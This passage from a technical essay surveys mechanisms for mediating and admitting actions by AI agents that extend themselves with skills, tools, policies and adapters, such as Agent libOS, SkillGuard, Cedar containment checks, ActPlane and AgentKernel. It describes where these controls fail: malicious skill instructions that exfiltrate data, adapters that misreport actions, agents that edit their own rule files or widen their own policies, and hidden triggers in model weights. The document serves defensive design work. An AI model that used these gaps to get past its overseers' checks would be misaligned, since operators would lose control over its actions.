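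Most working systems for agents belong in the bottom left cell. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a prototype for agents that add to their own abilities by loading skills, writing tools and starting sub-agents. Let A be the set of actions the agent can request and C its authority over resources that already exist. The design principle is

A grows ⇏ C grows.

If the accounting agent writes a tool that deletes ledger entries, the model can then call it, but the call fails because the agent has no permission to delete them.

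For each request r from an agent process p, the system applies this rule:

admit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all six terms must be true.

- live(p): the process is still active.
- cap(C, r): it holds a capability for this operation on this resource, such as appending to the ledger.
- ceiling(M, r): the request is within the limits M of the current task. An agent that may normally append to the ledger could not do so during a read-only audit. This term has an effect only if the operator has set such limits.
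- policyOrHuman(p, r): a fixed policy or a person approves the request.
- budget(p, r): the process has not used up its allowance of tool calls, data, processor time or other resources.
- primitive(r): the request goes through one of the system's own operations, which identifies the exact resource and checks access to it.

Because the terms are independent, a person who clicks "approve" cannot make up for a missing capability.

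A second rule covers information leaving the system. Agent libOS labels data by sensitivity and combines the labels of everything that contributed to a message. An agent with permission to send email still cannot send payroll data to a recipient who isn't cleared to see it. For some sensitive messages, a person can grant a release valid only for one exact message and one recipient.

The system also records what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service. If it crashes before a reply arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the action. This avoids paying a supplier twice, but someone may have to find out whether the first payment went through.

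Zhang tested the rules with 33 scripted tasks. All 119 effects that took place were authorized, and Agent libOS refused none of the 119 permitted attempts. Three deliberately simple alternatives each allowed 20 unauthorized effects on the same scripts. Removing Agent libOS's separation between processes' data allowed two unauthorized effects, and letting child processes keep too much authority allowed one. Removing approval of individual operations allowed none, so these tests provide no evidence that such approval prevents unauthorized effects.

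The scripts isolate the system's behavior from the model's judgment, and Zhang does not present the two zeros as estimates of risk in ordinary use. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks, but they covered only four kinds of work and one model configuration.

Zhang also lists exceptions to the rules. An agent receives permission to use any new object it creates. When an operator starts an agent from an approved package, the system can create a private workspace and grant the file permissions listed in the package, but only for that workspace. For Git, the system runs a limited read-only inspection before the usual permission check, then repeats it as part of the checked operation. An operator can also deliberately grant more authority at any time.

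### Permissions from a skill's manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives permissions from a skill's manifest instead of the user's request. It translates each tool call into a general permission, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and compares it with the permissions in force for the session. For shell commands, which can do many things at once, a small AI agent first infers which permissions the command and its scripts need.

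One test skill edits Word documents. An attacker adds an instruction to run a "backup" script, which sends the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest includes reading files but not posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

The experiment tested malicious versions of 50 skills on three coding agents, for 150 runs per type of attack. SkillGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 53 to 31 when the malicious instruction blended into the skill's normal work, and from 55 to 27 when it was obvious. The agents completed 108 of 124 legitimate tasks without SkillGuard and 100 with it, and the entire drop came from Codex CLI.

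SkillGuard prevented only about half of the attacks that had succeeded, largely because permissions describe behavior only coarsely. One malicious skill forwarded every message in the user's inbox to another address, and SkillGuard did not block it because the manifest already allowed the skill to send email. Another skill changed politically sensitive words in a document, which required the same permissions as any other edit.

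The manifests also favored the defense because the researchers wrote them from the harmless versions of the skills, so the attacker could not request extra permissions. In a public marketplace, whoever publishes a malicious skill could also write its manifest. The gate would then have to make an admission decision about whether a word-processing skill should be able to post data to the web.

### Certificates that expire

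Some actions need evidence, such as a person's approval or a second opinion from other models, that a program can't gather in the moment before acting. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that collects this evidence in advance and lets it authorize one specific action for a short time. The design is for agents that operate cloud infrastructure and may propose changing a firewall or replacing a database password.

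A gate first turns the proposal into a precise contract, which names the resources and the conditions that must hold. It then scores the possible consequences. Actions that affect more systems, expose sensitive data or are hard to reverse score higher and need stronger approval. If the proposal passes, the gate signs a certificate that covers the contract, a hash of the evidence and the version of the policy.

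The agent never holds the credentials for the infrastructure. A separate broker uses them, after checking that

- the signature is valid and the certificate covers this contract,
- the certificate has not expired or been revoked,
- the policy has not changed since approval, and
- the system's current state still agrees with the evidence, within a set tolerance.

If the gate approves a firewall change at noon and an engineer changes the same firewall a few minutes later, the approval is outdated. The check at the moment of action then fails, and the broker does not make the approved change. A SkillGuard permission, by contrast, can cover many actions during a session, even if conditions have changed since it was granted.

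The certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. An attacker who controls an authorized monitoring service can sign false reports. He and Yu acknowledge that their design does not remove this risk. They built a prototype and ran 2,500 admission attempts with 500 labeled contracts. They describe the results as preliminary measurements of feasibility, so the results are not evidence of how well the design would stop a determined attacker.

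### The cost of checking every action

A check at the moment of action runs for every action, whereas an admission check runs once per version. Whether the added time matters depends on how often the code acts. If an automatic check takes 20 milliseconds and the invoice adapter books 10,000 entries a month, the checks add 200 seconds a month. Hu and colleagues' mediator would process a disk's commands one at a time, so at 100,000 commands a second it would have only 10 microseconds for each and might not keep up.

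With language models, a refusal can add more time than the check itself. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the models processed 24.7 percent more text on average with SkillGuard. The average run with Codex CLI rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because the agent made new plans after a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop instead, and its average fell from 338 to 193 seconds. Zhang did not measure how Agent libOS affects speed.

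Human approval takes much more time. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 ledger entries, that would take about 83 hours a month. At that volume, people soon approve actions without really checking them. SkillGuard reduces the number of prompts by letting users approve a type of action for a whole session, but users then don't see later actions of that type.

None of these experiments measured approval fatigue. In the SkillGuard tests, a script approved every request that the manifest declared. Pan and colleagues argue that the defense should work better in practice because real users would sometimes refuse. That is true of attentive users, but a tired user who approves everything would do no better than the script. SkillGuard's design also allows it to ask about permissions missing from the manifest. The script did not approve those, so a tired user who did would do worse than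 the script.

### Actions outside the mediator's view

A mediator can check an action only if it arrives in a form the mediator can interpret. PACE can trace a password that an agent has encoded in one of several standard ways, but it can miss one that the model has paraphrased or split into pieces. It also cannot detect a second action that a tool takes internally. In Agent libOS, an authorized native program can act outside the system's own operations, with all the rights of the user account that runs it.

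Even a familiar command can trigger other actions. Git, for example, can run programs named in a project's configuration, so permission to run any Git command is much broader than it sounds. Zhang therefore replaced the general command with a fixed set of operations, such as viewing changes or sending them to an existing server. This blocks many indirect ways to trigger other actions, but engineers have to do similar work for every complex tool, and agents can't use functions left out of the set.

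A system can refuse any operation it has no description for, as PACE does. Each gap in the descriptions then blocks legitimate work.

### Harmless actions that add up

Suppose the accounting agent may make payments of up to $1,000 each. Ten payments of $900 to the same attacker all pass, and the company loses $9,000. The rule for a single payment aᵢ is

aᵢ ≤ 1,000,

but the company also needs a rule for the total,

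a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B,

where B is, for example, the daily limit for one supplier. To apply it, the mediator has to remember earlier payments and count those from all the agents and adapters that can pay that supplier.

A total works only if someone knows what to count. In an example from He and Yu, an operations agent opens a firewall, expands an account's permissions, restores an older version of a program and exports logs. Each step may be a reasonable response to an outage, but together they could expose private data through a flaw that the newer version had fixed. The broker's checks compare one contract with the current state, so they would catch this combination only if the policy described it in advance.

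Labels on data can stop a common sequence in which an agent reads something confidential and then sends it elsewhere, but they can also block harmless messages. Agent libOS keeps the payroll label even when the model seems not to have used the payroll data, so the agent might be unable to send an ordinary reply to a supplier.

### What admission still contributes

Admission sets the permissions that a mediator later enforces. If the gate grants the invoice adapter permission to make payments because its manifest lists that permission, SkillGuard and Agent libOS may later allow those payments. A check at the moment of action can correct an excessive grant only if it compares the action with another source, such as the user's request in PACE or a task limit in Agent libOS.

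Admission also reduces the number of attacks that later checks have to stop. In the earlier example, 1,200 of the 10,000 skills were malicious, and the trial run missed 156 of them. If a later check stopped half of the remaining attacks, 78 malicious skills could still do harm, compared with 600 if the company had skipped the trial run. The protection would be weaker if both defenses missed the same attacks. Both would probably miss a skill that forwards email to an address the company has approved, because neither the trial run nor a permission check would find anything forbidden.

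Some mistakes involve no forbidden action that a mediator could block. For example, a program that forecasts the company's cash needs may only read data and display a number. If the number is wrong, the program has violated no permission, and a mediator could detect the error only by repeating the calculation. Independent tests before admission are a better defense against such errors. They are also useful where a mediator can block errors, because an adapter whose proposals are usually wrong will book very few invoices, even if a good mediator keeps it safe.

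Finally, admission can establish where a check at the moment of action is unnecessary. If an analysis proves that a date-formatting program cannot open files or contact the network, there is little reason to inspect each date it produces. The mail skills need the check because their code lets the model write the message. Both decisions depend on evidence about the artifact and can be made without knowing who wrote it.

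## Policies and adapters that change or support the gate

Every check described so far relies on a policy to state what an artifact may do, and many also rely on adapters to carry out exactly what the gate approved. An agent can write both. Harm from a faulty program is limited by that program's own privileges, but a faulty policy changes the privileges that other artifacts receive. A faulty adapter may carry out a different action from the one it reported to the gate.

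If the accounting agent could install a policy that admits anything in its own workspace, its next artifact would pass without any attack on the gate. The gate therefore must not use a new policy to decide whether to admit that same policy.

### When a new policy may replace the old one

Let A(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. A generated policy P′ may replace P automatically only if

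A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

In words, everything the new policy allows, the old one already allowed. Any other change needs approval from someone with authority that the agent doesn't hold. *Progent* (2025), which describes a system for restricting agents' tool calls, applies this rule to policy updates during a task. A solver checks each update, and anything that expands the permitted calls waits for approval. Between approvals, the permissions can only shrink:

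A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The rule avoids circularity if the gate treats "approve a wider policy" like any other request. P does not allow the agent to make that request, and every automatic replacement allows only what P allowed, so no series of automatic changes can let the agent approve a wider policy. A person still has to write the first policy and name the approvers. If no policy exists yet, P allows nothing, so any policy that permits something is wider than P.

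A small policy for the accounting agent shows how the rule works:

1. Permit reading files in the invoice folder.
2. Permit appending ledger entries of up to $5,000.
3. Forbid appending entries to a closed month.

The policy allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The agent first proposes lowering the limit in rule 2 to $2,000. The old policy already allowed every entry that the new one allows, so the gate can install the change. The agent then proposes deleting rule 3. This would shorten the policy but also widen it, because it would allow a $400 entry in a month that the accountants have closed. That one request is enough to break containment, so the change has to wait for the head of accounting.

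Containment compares two policies on the same data, so it does not detect permissions that widen when the data changes. If a rule permits payments to "approved suppliers", an agent that can edit the list of suppliers can widen its own permissions without changing the policy. The gate has to protect such lists as carefully as the rules.

The test also works only for policies that permit or forbid requests. A scheduler policy of the kind the eBPF verifier checks divides processor time, so giving one task less means giving another more, and neither version of the policy is simply narrower than the other.

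### How Cedar checks containment

Testing a few sample requests cannot establish containment, because the one request that breaks it may not be in the sample. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, comes with a tool that covers every possible request. The tool translates each set of rules into a logical formula and passes the formulas to a solver. For containment, the solver looks for a request r that satisfies

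allowed by P′(r) ∧ not allowed by P(r).

For the lower limit, the solver would need an entry in an open month that is at most $2,000 but more than $5,000, and none exists. For the deleted rule, it needs an entry of at most $5,000 in a closed month, such as the $400 entry. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same method for testing whether two policies are equivalent. They are equivalent if the solver finds no request that only one of them allows. *Cedar* (2024) explains that if the solver finds such a request, the tool turns it into a concrete counterexample that a person can read.

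This works because Cedar's designers left out features that a solver could not handle reliably. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a positive result holds for all possible requests, and a negative one means at least one real counterexample exists. AWS has proved that the translation into formulas is correct, but the solver can still contain errors, like those that Philipp's certificate checkers exposed.

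The comparison has four possible outcomes: the new policy is equivalent, less permissive, more permissive or incomparable, meaning each policy allows something the other doesn't. Only equivalent and less permissive policies satisfy the containment rule. If the agent had submitted both changes together, the result would have been incomparable, and the harmless lower limit would have been delayed along with the rule deletion.

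### Narrower policies that stop legitimate work

A policy that allows nothing satisfies the containment rule perfectly, but it also stops the company from booking invoices.

The mistake can be much less obvious, as in an example from AWS. A photo-sharing service lets people view and comment on their own photos and on public image files. A developer splits this rule into three to make it easier to read. One of the new rules forbids access to private files, which also locks owners out of their own private photos. Cedar's tool reports that the new policy is less permissive, so a gate that checked only containment would install it.

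A second condition can prevent this. Let L be the set of requests that must remain possible. The gate then requires

L ⊆ A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The company might put two tasks in L: reading the invoice folder, and appending entries of up to $1,000 in open months. The agent could still lower the limit to $2,000, but not to $500. Somebody has to decide what belongs in L, and a task left out by mistake has no protection.

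Comparing single requests can also miss tasks the agent can no longer do, if a policy takes earlier actions into account. Suppose a new policy lets the agent see suppliers' bank details whenever it reads an invoice, and an existing rule blocks email once the agent has seen bank details. The agent can now read more, but it can no longer read an invoice and then email a summary.

*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for policies of this kind, compares whole sequences of actions. In one test, a change meant to widen a policy raised the number of permitted sequences from 11 to 15 but dropped one of the original 11. A simpler change, raising a message quota from five to ten, kept all 63 old sequences and allowed 2,047 in total. The checks approved none of the 30 revisions in the study that broke old work, although these cases are not a representative sample of real policy changes.

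Permissions can also be too narrow from the start. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) gave agents only the write operations that appeared in one known solution to each task. On tasks without an attack, agents with unrestricted access succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions. Agents with the narrow permissions succeeded in 60 of 68 sessions under one control system and 59 of 67 under another.

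### How accurately models write policies

The containment rule limits the damage from a bad policy, but how often it is needed depends on how well models write policies. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) gave a model 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy hidden from the model. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 of them (66 percent) were equivalent to the reference.

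Their own system, AutoCedar, splits the work into stages:

1. A model breaks the requirements into small conditions, such as "the track is not under embargo".
2. A person or another model reviews each condition.
3. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors, which the policy must allow, and ceilings, which it must not exceed.
4. A model writes the complete policy.
5. Cedar's solver checks it against the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with a counterexample, and tries again.

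The model cannot change the floors and ceilings while it writes the policy. With this process, the same model produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 of the 200 cases (89 percent). All 197 policies it completed passed their checks, but 19 of them were not equivalent to the reference.

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of this. Suppose the intended rule is that members of a band may download the tracks on its new album. If the policy's vocabulary records that someone is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, the policy lets members of any band download the tracks. No later check can detect the error, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

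*Reparo* (2026) tested policies that models wrote from the contents of software repositories. After automatic repairs, nearly all were valid in their policy language, and those from Claude Sonnet 5 were valid without exception. But validity shows only that a policy is well formed. The study also compared the policies' decisions with independently generated expected answers:

| Policy language | Decisions that agreed with the expected answer |
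|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

Agreement was lower in the languages whose test cases involved more conditions. More than a third of the Cedar and Rego cases depended on six or more conditions, while most OpenFGA cases depended on one or none. Even if a model got each condition right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 83 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements may also come from errors in the expected answers.

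At these error rates, a gate should not install a model's first policy for a system without review. Once a reviewed policy is in force, containment catches any later version that allows more than that policy does, but it cannot catch excess permissions already in the reviewed policy.

### Who may write ActPlane's rules

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe ActPlane, a system that lets agents write rules and enforces them in the Linux kernel. It accepts only rules that restrict, so it doesn't need a solver. They have agents write the rules because most instructions to agents are too vague to enforce directly. In 64 software projects, they found 1,127 instructions that software could in principle check by observing an agent's actions or files. Nearly three quarters of these depended on the project or the current task. For example, enforcing "Run the tests before committing" requires knowing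 which command runs the tests.

An ActPlane rule names a source, such as the agent's process or a file of secrets, and an operation that the source may affect, such as starting a program or contacting a network address. The rule also specifies whether ActPlane blocks a matching operation, ends the process or only notifies the agent. A rule can include a condition about earlier events, such as that the tests have passed since the last code change. It can also include a reason, which helps the agent correct its behavior. To track data, ActPlane labels any process that reads a file of secrets and passes the label on to whatever that process writes or starts. A rule can then prevent labeled processes from using the network.

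Authority depends on when a rule is loaded. A privileged process loads the first set before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change it. These rules bind the agent in the same way whether a person or another agent wrote them, which is the uniform principle applied to policies. While it runs, the agent may add rules for itself and its sub-agents:

rules(sub-agent) = rules(parent) ∪ added rules.

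Adding restrictions can only reduce what an agent may do, so the kernel enforces containment by confirming that an addition leaves the inherited rules unchanged. An inherited rule may exempt anything with a certain label, so ActPlane also rejects additions that would let the agent create that label itself and avoid the rule.

Basing authority on loading order is safe only if the agent cannot edit the rules that load first. Some coding agents can rewrite their own settings files. If ActPlane's initial rules were in such a file, an agent could delete a restriction and start its next session without it. A company should therefore apply the containment rule between sessions too.

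Generated rules also interfere with legitimate work. A model translated 38 instructions into rules, which Zheng and colleagues tested on 190 recorded sequences of agent work. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 86 of the 114 sequences that broke an instruction, but it wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 that complied, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

In another test, an agent wrote safety rules for 361 tasks from their descriptions alone. The rules stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that had occurred without ActPlane, but they also triggered in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

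### Adapters that the gate has to trust

A correct policy helps little if an adapter misreports what it does. Suppose the invoice adapter holds the company's credentials for the accounting service and declares that its next operation will append an entry to the ledger. The policy permits this, so the gate lets the adapter proceed. The adapter instead uses the credentials to make a payment, which the gate never checked.

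Liu's benchmark shows how much can depend on this trust. It tests HCP, a runtime that checks each agent tool call against the caller's permissions. Local adapters declare which permissions an operation needs, what effects it has and which data it accepts. They also determine which resource a request refers to, such as the file behind a name. HCP trusts all of this. It runs adapters in its own process without a sandbox, so a malicious adapter could call HCP's internal functions or change its data.

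HCP blocked all 18 attacks in the main test and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A separately written control system that made the same checks did equally well. All 18 attacks succeeded against a setup without authorization checks. The attacks included misleading tool descriptions, stolen references to data and reused approvals. None came from a dishonest adapter, a case Liu explicitly excludes, so the results are evidence only of how HCP handles misbehaving agents and callers when its adapters are honest.

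Two other results suggest that an adapter could cause unauthorized reads or leaks if it misreported a file's identity or sensitivity. Liu modified HCP to accept the caller's claim about which resource a request concerned, and this allowed an unauthorized read. In tests with real tool servers, a secret with a missing or wrong label leaked under every defense.

### AgentKernel's three adapters

One response is to keep the number of trusted adapters small. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that an agent can reach through only three adapters, one each for models, tools and storage. The company doesn't have to add another trusted adapter for every service the agent uses. The trusted computing base still includes all three adapters and the kernel behind them, and the paper does not claim that the base as a whole is small.

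In AgentKernel, as in Silverlock's architecture, an agent gets only the permissions that every limit allows, here those set by the developer, the operator and the current context. AgentKernel also fixes each agent's maximum permissions in a signed identity record, and the agent cannot exceed them even if an operator approves a policy that is too broad. This gives some protection against a mistaken approval, which the containment rule alone does not.

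In this design, the invoice adapter would be an ordinary tool behind the trusted tool adapter. Before the invoice adapter ran, AgentKernel would work out which files and network addresses it needed, and the Linux kernel would enforce that list for the adapter and every process it started. A malicious invoice adapter could not open the payroll files. But if its credentials also covered payments, a list of addresses would not stop a payment, because appending entries and making payments may use the same address.

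The protection also fails if the agent has another way to reach a tool or database, such as a leftover password. Zou and colleagues leave closing such routes to whoever installs the system. They argue from the design that the security properties hold, but have not verified them mechanically.

### Verifying, auditing or isolating the invoice adapter

For an adapter that holds credentials, the company has three main options:

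| Option | What it involves for the invoice adapter | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Prove that the adapter's only call to the accounting service is to append an entry | The specification and proof tools, and that the proof covers the version in use |
| Audit | Compare the effects the adapter declares with the accounting service's own log | That the log is accurate and that the company can reverse any damage |
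| Isolate | Run the adapter in a separate process without credentials | The sandbox and the component that holds the credentials |

Verification would give the strongest evidence about a particular version, but the company would have to repeat it whenever the agent changed the code. It would also have to cover everything the adapter can reach. If the adapter shares a process with the gate, a proof about its calls to the accounting service is not enough, because the adapter could change the gate's memory.

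Auditing is easier to introduce, but it finds harm only after it has happened, and small samples miss rare problems. Suppose the adapter makes 10 false declarations in a month with 10,000 entries. An accountant who checks a random 2 percent of the entries has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one. Automatically comparing every declaration with the log would work much better, provided the adapter cannot write to the log.

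Isolation suits the invoice adapter best, because the company can divide it into two parts. The larger part reads invoices and works out the entries. It changes often, so the agent can write it, and it runs in a sandbox with access only to the invoice folder. The other is a short program that holds the credentials and can only append entries. Engineers verify or review this program once and rarely change it. It can also act as the mediator, although Hu and colleagues do not claim that a mediator makes the trusted part of a system smaller.

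Under a uniform rule, the choice between these options depends on the evidence about the adapter and not on who wrote it.

### Adapters made of model weights

The word "adapter" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. A model-weight adapter is a small file of numbers that alters a model's behavior, for example to make it better at reading invoices. A common type leaves the model's original table of weights W in place and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

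W′ = W + UV.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W.

A gate can hash such a file, check its format and make sure that no program is hidden inside. But it cannot trace the file's instructions to a forbidden operation, as the eBPF verifier does with a program, because the file's numbers contain no instructions. The file's effect also depends on the model it modifies, so the gate has to test the two together.

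Trial runs can miss a hidden trigger in a weight adapter, just as random tests can miss one in a program. If the model misreads bank account numbers for only one of the company's 2,000 suppliers, a trial with invoices from 100 randomly chosen suppliers has a 5 percent chance of including that one. An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears in no existing invoice. A gate should therefore not treat an inspection that found nothing in a weight adapter as a reason to give the model more privileges.

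If a model only proposes actions, a weight adapter cannot widen the model's permissions, and a mediator can still refuse a payment to the wrong account. The risk is greater if the model is part of the gate. AgentKernel, for example, can use a language model to judge ambiguous actions. A new adapter for that model could change which actions pass, just as a new policy would. Cedar's solver cannot compare the model's judgments before and after the change, so the gate cannot establish that the new version is narrower. The gate should treat the adapter as a widening and require approval from someone with authority the agent lacks.
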